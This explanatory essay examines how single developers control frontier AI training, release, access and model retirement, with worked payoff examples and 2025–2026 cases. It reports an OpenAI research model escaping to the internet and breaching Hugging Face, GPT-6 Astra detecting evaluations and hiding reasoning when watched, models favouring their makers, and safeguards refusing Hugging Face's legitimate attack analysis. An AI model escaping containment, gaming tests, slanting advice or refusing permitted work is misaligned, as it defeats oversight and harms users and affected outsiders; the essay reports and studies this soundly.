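# Control of frontier AI training and deployment by a single dominant party

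## What it means for one party to control a shared AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is software that has learned from enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and people use it to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Very few organisations can build one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The report also estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life. Nearly all of them depend on a model that others trained and can change.

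The controlling party is the person, group, company or state whose decision settles how a model is trained and deployed. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or only to the developer's own staff. A minority stakeholder is anyone who is affected by these decisions but cannot settle them. This includes small investors, business customers, ordinary users, partner governments and people who have never used the system. "Minority" refers to deciding power, not the number of people, and a developer's users can outnumber its directors by many millions to one.

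Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, model an AI system as a function $f$ that takes a request and the stated preferences $P_1, \dots, P_n$ of everyone the system affects, and returns an answer. In this model, the controlling company decides what $f$ is, rather than stating a preference as one of the $n$ people.

### The decisions, in order

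Developers produce a model in a sequence of steps called the training pipeline. Bachmann and colleagues start the pipeline earlier than most engineers would, with the question of whether anyone should build a system for a given purpose. For a general-purpose model, the developer's executives in effect answer that question once, when they approve the project, and customers later use the model for purposes that nobody considered then.

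Next, the developer's staff and hired data workers collect raw data, mostly from the internet, then clean and filter it. They decide which topics and languages to include and what to remove as harmful, private or duplicated. Bachmann and colleagues point out that although the data comes from many sources, a small group writes the rules for selecting it.

In pre-training, which comes next, the model learns general patterns from the data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips that some developers own and others rent. Research leads choose the network's design and how much computing power to use. The design affects how biased the model is and how far anyone can explain its answers, and people can care about both without knowing anything about network design.

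Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In post-training, the developer shapes the model with further examples and rewards for good outputs, so someone must decide what counts as good. Human raters make many of these judgements, and they disagree with one another. The developer writes their instructions and chooses how to combine their answers. Many developers also write a model specification, a set of rules for how the model should behave.

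Engineers then connect the model to software tools and to filters that block harmful content. They usually also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation and that users seldom see. A different company often does part of this work, as when a retailer builds a customer service chatbot on another firm's model.

Then someone has to approve the release. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling severe risks, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness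 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

A model's public release is rarely its first deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with separate safeguards for each phase. During internal deployment, staff may connect a model to the wider internet, the company's chat system and its code, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A model can harm outsiders even before internal deployment. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in any decision about that model.

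The developer still makes decisions about the system after release. It monitors use, retrains the model on new data, changes the terms of service and retires old versions. Outsiders see little of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is limited public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, especially those that companies use only internally.

### Formal and practical control

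Formal control is the legal right to approve or block a training run or a release. A board, a founder with extra votes per share or, in some cases, a government can hold this right. Practical control is the ability to get such a decision carried out. It depends on who has the chips and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and on whether the staff who run the machines will cooperate. If a board can legally halt a run but nobody in the data centre would follow its order, the board has only formal control.

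A developer can also have legal rights over a model without controlling it in practice. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may keep every legal right in it and still be unable to recall it. Developers who keep their weights secret also lose some control through distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires an existing strong model, so it spreads capabilities without advancing the frontier.

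On 20 September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the network's address-lookup settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI kept its authority over the run, but its practical control was weakened while the gap stayed open. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built what it calls a Control Room, which IT之家 reported can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. The mechanism is part of the shared computing infrastructure, so it works whether or not a research team has written its own off switch. Whoever may give that order has direct practical control.

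An AI system can have a single controller even when several companies develop competing systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites 2025 figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The market is concentrated but has real rivals, and each rival's system has a single controller. A business that dislikes how OpenAI trains its models can buy from Google, but it has no vote at either company.

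Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They run one of the competitors, but their point is fair to the extent that customers can easily switch suppliers. A firm that has built its products around one model may face a dominant party even in a market with three suppliers, and having several suppliers helps little if they all make the same choice.

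### Five ways to lose

The mildest harm to other people is neglect, where the controller does not take their interests into account. Bachmann and colleagues observe that AI systems often have no channel for the preferences of the people they affect, and compare this to a more extreme form of dictatorship. Equal treatment does not prevent neglect, because a system can treat everyone equally by ignoring them all.

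A controller can also slant the system against some of the people who use it. Bachmann and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students find a degree course. If it repeatedly leaves out small specialised universities that offer a suitable course, those universities lose applicants. The students have no way to notice, because each answer looks reasonable on its own.

The third loss is exclusion, where the controller refuses or restricts access, or withdraws it from someone who has come to rely on it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats restricted access and the power to rewrite terms of service as problems in their own right, however accurate the system may be. Telling users how a model weighs its inputs does not give them an alternative to it. When users have no alternative, the controller can demand too much in return for access, which is the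 fourth loss. It may demand money, data or a commitment to buy other products.

The fifth and gravest loss is that a controller may use the system to take power over other people, up to helping someone seize a state. In September 2026 Altman warned that one person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI to push a worldview on everyone else, and called the possible results "extremely dystopian" (Free Press Journal, *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). Milder forms already exist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines AI systems that states use for surveillance, policing and war, and counts a system as more centralised when the executive has more control over it and fewer institutions can veto or constrain it. One of its cases, Russia's Sfera system, is exempt from any legal oversight of biometric systems.

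This loss differs from the others because it can destroy the means of undoing them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions over to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may still keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Someone who takes power through an AI system has reason to remove all of these.

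### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model for its own use, and two other firms rely on the same model. The company can choose option X, which concentrates training on its own line of work, or option Y, which spreads the effort more evenly. The benefits, in some common unit, are as follows.

| | Company (controller) | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
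| Option Y | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The company picks X because it gets 10 instead of 8. Each of the other firms loses 5 as a result, even if the company wishes them no harm.

If each firm now has an outside option worth 3, such as an older model from a rival, it would stay under Y, because 6 beats 3, and leave under X. If the firms' leaving reduces the company's payoff by 4 in total, X is worth only 10 − 4 = 6 to the company, and it picks Y. If the loss is 1, X is worth 9 and the company picks X again. The firms have the same alternative in both cases, so the company's choice depends on how much it needs them. The break-even loss is 2. If the loss is smaller, the firms still gain by leaving (3 each instead of 1), but they have no influence over the training.

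A workable exit is one of four kinds of protection, and a say in the choice is another. With one vote each, Y wins by two to one. If the company holds most of the votes, the firms' votes can't prevent X. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes a sensible test, which is that participation is real if the risks participants raise change the design, or suspend or end the deployment. A survey that had none of these effects would leave the company at X.

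Limits on the permitted choices work differently, because they leave the decision with the company but reduce its options. A rule that no firm may receive less than 3 would remove X but would not guarantee Y. If a third option gave the company 9 and the firms 3 each, the company would prefer it to Y and could choose it within the rule. An outside option worth 3 has the same weakness. Either measure guarantees each firm only 3, and the company can keep any further gains it finds.

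The remaining protection is liability for bad choices. If the company had to compensate each firm for the 5 it loses under X, it would pay 10 and end with nothing, so it would choose Y. But if the firms win full compensation only with probability $p$, X is worth $10 - 10p$ to the company on average, and the company prefers Y only when $p$ is above one in five. That threshold is much harder to reach when the company holds the evidence about its training choice and the firms may never learn that Y was possible.

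The outcome changes again if the company can charge what it likes. Its best plan is then to choose Y and bill each firm 5, which leaves it with 18 and the firms back at 1. The firms now get the better model, but they lose because the company overcharges them for it. If each firm had an outside option worth 3, the company could bill it at most 3.

### Why people want central control

One argument for a single controller is that it makes responsibility clear. When one party decides, the people it harms know whom to blame and sue, and a regulator knows whom to order to stop. Spreading decisions across developers, software suppliers and customers can leave nobody answerable. In an IBM survey from June 2026, two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Wang (2026) cites that figure in *Final Authority in AI Governance* to argue that the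 organisations using the models should have more authority instead. In Wang's view, the developer has "authority without consequence" because it can judge a model's dangers in general but does not know a hospital's disclosure rules or a bank's approval chain, and does not usually bear the direct consequences of a mistake there. Wang works for a company and is promoting a governance method from earlier work, so the comparison is not neutral. The objection is still a good one, and central control makes responsibility clear only if somebody can hold the controller accountable.

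Security is a stronger argument for control by one party. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can watch for misuse, cut off abusers and fix a faulty safeguard for every user at once. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, whose safeguards are also easier to remove and whose users may be unmonitored. But the same control lets the developer cut off anyone else.

The third argument for control by a single party is that it can slow down. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it tested smaller ones. The company acknowledged significant costs and research delays, and the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to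 the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A project that needed many owners to agree might have spent more than two weeks debating whether to accept those costs.

Wang accepts much of this. A developer may see a jump in dangerous capability before any customer could, and Wang thinks the developer often needs strong authority over whether to release a model at all. But Wang denies that this authority should extend to each ordinary action a customer later takes with the model. That seems right, and it considerably narrows the case for central control, because a developer can have the power to stop in an emergency without the power to set everyone's terms. That emergency power is also limited, since OpenAI could halt only its own runs, and the company that decided to stop would also decide when it was safe to start again.

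## How training choices shape what every user receives

Suppose the owner of an AI company wants its chatbot to criticize the company less harshly. The owner could intervene at six points between the raw data and the finished product. These interventions differ in how quickly they take effect, how many employees would have to cooperate, and how much an outsider would notice.

### From a preference to an answer

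Engineers could filter harsh news coverage of the company out of the training data. The model would then know less about the company's scandals, and users could not tell from any single answer that anything was missing. The owner could also have the model specification rewritten so that the model is supposed to give the company the benefit of the doubt, but this would affect the model's behaviour only once the developer used the new specification in training.

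A company could bias a model in its own favor through the raters, people or other AI systems, who compare the model's answers during training. A sentence in their instructions asking for "fairness to the company" would slightly bias every comparison. Human raters might object to the instruction or tell a journalist about it, but AI raters are less likely to do so.

Reward design turns these judgements into a number that training increases. Let $q$ be an answer's quality and $c$ how favourable it is to the company, both from 0 to 1, and let the reward be $r = q + \lambda c$. If a frank answer has $q = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2$, and a softer one has $q = 0.7$ and $c = 0.7$, the softer answer gets the higher reward when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2, despite its lower quality. Raters who slightly prefer polite answers about their employer have the same effect, even if nobody writes $\lambda$ into the code.

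Such a slant may also be hard to train away. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the affected questions have no single correct answer to reward, and that the bias can't be measured from one answer.

A system prompt can change a model's behavior without any training. An employee types a sentence, which then applies to every conversation. Businesses that build on a model can do the same. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes chatbots that promoted sponsored books to shoppers. The chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and kept most of their caveats for the unsponsored ones. They rarely made outright false claims.

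Finally, the developer can change the software around the model, such as the search tool, the filters or the code that assembles the prompt. It can also replace the model with a new version under the same product name. Developers publish little about how long any of this takes, so the times and staffing below are rough estimates.

| Route | Time to reach users | People needed | What an outsider can see |
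|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Months, with the next pre-training run | A data team | Almost nothing |
| Model specification | Hours to edit, weeks to train in | A few authors and the training staff | The text, if the developer publishes it |
| Rater instructions | Weeks | A few authors, plus any human raters | Usually nothing |
| Reward design | Weeks | A small research team | Only the resulting behaviour |
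| System prompt | Minutes | One person with access | The text, if the developer publishes it or a user extracts it |
| Unannounced update | Hours to days | One or a few engineers | Different answers, with no stated cause |

### Grok in 2025

The quick routes are the best documented because they went wrong in public at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, replies to people on X, the social network Musk also owns.

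In February 2025, Grok's system prompt was changed to exclude sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) recounts that xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged the change. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and gave the same explanation in May.

The May change took effect early on the 14th, and Grok began to post about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, which IT-Online reproduced, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's own policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompts. The company promised further checks on employees and a 24-hour monitoring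 team. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, the public code-sharing site.

Publishing the prompt soon proved useful. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

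xAI later gave a different one. In the account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought a set of old instructions back into use, and it stayed live for 16 hours. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI removed the code, promised to publish the new prompt and insisted that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the wording that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) carried.

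That last claim is hard to accept in full. A prompt acts on the dispositions a model has acquired in training, and an instruction to be blunt doesn't by itself explain praise for Hitler. Czopek's article lists Grok's training among the likely causes. Outsiders could read the weekend's change to the prompt, but they could not test how much of the output came from that change, the old instructions or the model.

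In another 2025 episode, which involved no obvious tampering, a blog post described Grok consulting Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Finke and Casper later gave that post to a newer model, Grok 4.3, and asked whether they should change their dealings with xAI. It answered that they need not, calling the behaviour a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had acknowledged and had fixed by adding a demand for independent analysis to the system prompt. Finke and Casper chose this answer as an extreme example, and Grok is not a neutral source. But if its account is right, xAI used the quickest available fix to mask behaviour that the model had acquired elsewhere.

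### Measuring the slant

Finke and Casper's main experiment tested whether such favouritism is systematic. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven companies to 21 of those companies' models, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable each response was. Because some scandals are worse than others, they checked whether a company's models responded more favourably to stories about that company than other companies' models did. On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about the model's maker and wholly unfavourable ones about the other companies.

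Models from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all favoured their makers ($p < 10^{-5}$), and xAI's scored 0.15. That is a larger bias than it sounds, because a model scoring near 1 would be too obviously biased to use. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or the Chinese company Alibaba, though a Google model helped to select the stories, which may have affected Google's result.

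Betley and colleagues tested advice unrelated to scandals. In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user named Anthropic than when they named a rival. OpenAI's GPT models were neutral, and Google's Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

In another test, the user has a job offer from a different company and asks only for research on whether interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in just over half of its answers about an Anthropic offer. Most other models did so less than 1% of the time.

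Many of these biases were small, and the researchers developed the tests mainly on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking. The two studies' findings on OpenAI also conflict, perhaps because judging a scandal and estimating a probability are different tasks.

A model may favour its developer even if nobody ordered it to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes models that preferred the company associated with whatever identity they were given. Models told they were "Kingo", a fictional system, strongly preferred Kingo's equally fictional maker. Just telling a model its name may therefore create some loyalty to its developer. Slanted advice affects users in much the same way whether or not the developer intended it.

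Political slant is harder to measure because there is no agreed neutral point, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared models with one another in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, how the writer of the description seemed to feel about the person. Asking for descriptions is closer to ordinary use than giving a model a political questionnaire.

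The answers varied with the prompt language and the developer's region. US models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from that of the developer, but models from the same country also differed when prompted in the same language. Among US models prompted in English, Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok more than Gemini.

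Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes of the pattern. The data available in a language could produce much of it without any decision by a government or an owner. Some evidence suggests that later training matters too. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that 18 models leaned towards Joe Biden before the 2024 US election, and that models trained to follow instructions leaned further than their base versions. Switching suppliers does little to protect users when the models lean the same way.

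Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to a target model and to models from other providers to test whether the target's answers stand out. Their comparisons include DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service and on Amazon's, and Meta's hosted chatbot alongside the open-weight Llama 4. If the same model answers differently on two services, the likely cause is something one of the hosts added, not the model's original training.

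### Effects on opinions and decisions

A chatbot's slant matters more if it influences people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them which they had. All three chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the researchers created the slant by adding hidden text to each input.

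In one task, participants played a mayor dividing funds among four services and discussed their plan with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. In a second task, on obscure political topics, the chatbot also changed opinions, though not in every group. About 54% of those with a slanted chatbot noticed the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing it protected them from its influence, but the sample was too small to rule out some protection. The study measured only immediate effects.

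Ordinary models can shift users' political views even without hidden instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. Aldahoul and Ibrahim judge this effect to be at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising.

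The largest experiments tested deliberate persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems moved opinions on British policy questions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, on a 100-point scale. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, the AI only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. Much of its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. People were bad at telling which claims were false, so accuracy depends heavily on whoever builds and runs the system.

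The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

If a tenth of an electorate had one such conversation, all pushing the same way on the same issue, average agreement with the policy would shift by roughly 1.3 points immediately afterwards, shrinking to about 0.2 points months later. The change in votes could be different. Repeated conversations might add up, and a model repeats the same slant to everyone, whereas the biases of many human advisers partly cancel out. But the effect could be smaller outside the study, because its participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival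 campaigns.

Fisher and colleagues cite a study which estimated that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. None of the chatbot experiments provides a comparable population-scale estimate. They show that a slanted assistant can change what individuals think and choose, but not that one has changed an election or a country's opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe how power could pass to the companies that supply persuasive AI. Even if every campaign had equal access to the best model, the developer could decide which positions the model would argue for.

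### Publishing the rules

An obvious remedy is for developers to publish their specifications and system prompts. Anthropic writes in its constitution that it doesn't want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users", and OpenAI's specification rules out "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Because these commitments are public, researchers can already treat favouritism as a failure to meet the developer's own standard. Finke and Casper found no comparable discussion of conflicts of interest from DeepSeek, so researchers have fewer stated commitments to judge it by.

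But a specification describes the behaviour a developer wants, and the measurements above show that a model can fall short of it. It doesn't reveal the data filters, the raters' instructions or the rewards. Readers also can't confirm that a published prompt is complete or still in use. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts in July 2025 when, by its own account, code upstream of the bot caused the trouble. A developer that had trained in a hidden loyalty, a disposition to serve someone without disclosing it, could still publish a faultless specification.

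Testing the model's behaviour fills part of this gap. The tester changes one detail that should not matter, such as the company named in a question, and compares many answers. An individual user can't easily do this. Someone with a job offer from Anthropic sees one plausible list of papers and can't see the list that another user would have received. A developer can also change a prompt in minutes, so a test result may be out of date soon after publication.

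Users have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that users can add when a chatbot has instructions to favour a sponsor. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Betley and colleagues had coding assistants grade answers carrying the names of different models, and found that a mild instruction to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's assistant but not in OpenAI's. A stricter instruction to load only the questions and answers worked for both because it kept the assistants from seeing the names, but it requires the user to know which detail is causing the bias.

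## Release, restriction and withdrawal of access

Those defences are useful only to someone who has the model. The developer also decides whether to release a model, who may use it, which functions they get, what they pay and how long it stays available. It can keep using the model itself, whatever it decides for other people.

### Whether to release a model

Withholding a dangerous model protects the people its users might have harmed, many of whom would never have used it themselves. But customers lose the model's benefits, and the developer loses sales. The developer loses more by waiting if rivals keep releasing models. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that each week of delay gives competitors time to win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI allowed for this pressure in 2025 by adding a clause to its safety framework saying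 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on mixed evidence. In one of its own tests of models operating a computer, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, down from 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so the 3.4% is weaker evidence than it looks. 80,000 Hours was arguing for a slowdown, and Astra may well be as safe as its score suggests, but the people who would suffer if it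 isn't had no part in the decision to release it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause had little effect on existing customers at first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic had released two new models three weeks earlier, shortly before its stock market debut. The post describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until the company's filters against misuse improve.

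### Selected users and restricted functions

A developer can also release a model to a few chosen users. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. It gave access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic explained that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. With early access, the partners could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

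Many outsiders also benefit. If Apple repairs a flaw in its phones, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a regional water company with its own ageing control software gets no such repair, and attackers may obtain a similar model before the company does. There is no agreed public standard for who belongs on the access list, so apart from White House influence, the water company's chance of a place depends on Anthropic's judgement.

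OpenAI mainly restricted Astra's functions. The company had classed the model's hacking abilities as critical, the top level in its safety framework, and gave only a small group of testers access to the full abilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI said at the launch that it would widen access and loosen those safeguards over time through a programme called Daybreak.

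This approach leaves most customers with nearly the whole model, but it hinders people doing legitimate security work. Hugging Face had already run into the problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Safeguards on frontier models blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers. A filter can't easily tell whether someone submitting attack code is investigating a break-in or planning one. A list of trusted users helps, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

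### The Cursor dispute

Cursor is a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, already owned xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company was withdrawing its models from Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel only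 within a limited period after the change of ownership. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not supply any future models during that time. The stated reason is plausible, and cancelling also suited OpenAI, which sells its own coding tool.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Users who wanted to keep using those models could have bought access from OpenAI directly or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor therefore had good alternatives, but a small firm that had built its product on OpenAI's models alone would have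 had eleven weeks to rebuild it, plus any remedies in its contract.

The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build two days earlier, kept OpenAI's existing models and can now offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The deal also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX uses OpenAI's models and their outputs, but Mint's *OpenAI reverses Grok Build (formerly Cursor) access cutoff plan after new deal* notes that the companies have released few details.

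OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. The programmers who use the tool kept their access, but they had no part in the threat or the settlement. Without knowing the settlement's terms, they can't judge how likely a second dispute is.

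### Retirement and price

Customers can also lose access to a model without any dispute with the provider. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models in its programming interface on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that software still calling one of these models after that date will get an error. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, stop working on the same day, so those customers have to repeat the training on a new model.

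Google redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones, as TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) describes. The customer's software keeps running, but the answers, speed and cost change, and a customer who missed the notice may not know why.

Retiring a model frees the developer's chips and staff for newer ones, and many customers end up with a better product. Retirement is worst for customers who had carefully tested a service around one model's behavior, because they must test it again. The recommended replacement can also change while they are testing. TecAdmin's calendar of 13 November listed GPT-6.1 Sol among the successors to the GPT-5 family, but by 1 December OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol.

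The new model may also cost more. Developers charge by the token, a short fragment of text. At the prices TecAdmin lists, a firm that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million back pays $650. The recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $2,000. TecAdmin suggests first testing a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, which would cost $200 and may be good enough. The firm's bill could therefore rise or fall, depending on how well Luna does the work the firm needs.

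### What the developer keeps for itself

When a developer withholds a model from customers, its staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The delay hurt Anthropic commercially, but its staff could use Mythos for research while nearly everyone else waited. Delaying a release for safety can therefore widen the gap between what a developer can do and what everyone else can.

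The size of this advantage is uncertain, and much of the evidence comes from developers. Anthropic, using its own models to rate the work, reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

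Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and its developer has it for 120 days before any rival has something comparable. In that time the developer does work that would previously have taken 180 days, a gain of 60 days. Withholding the model from the public does not reduce this gain; to do that, the developer would have to limit its own use of the model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, added an outline for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better and better successors without people.

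Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. In the example above, a 14-day wait would cut the developer's gain from 60 days to 53, a 60-day wait to 30, and a 90-day wait to 15. Amodei argues that the shorter wait at least stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and he said Anthropic may lengthen it. Anthropic's rivals don't have to wait, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep the period short. A law that made every company wait would remove that reason.

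Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He considers six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

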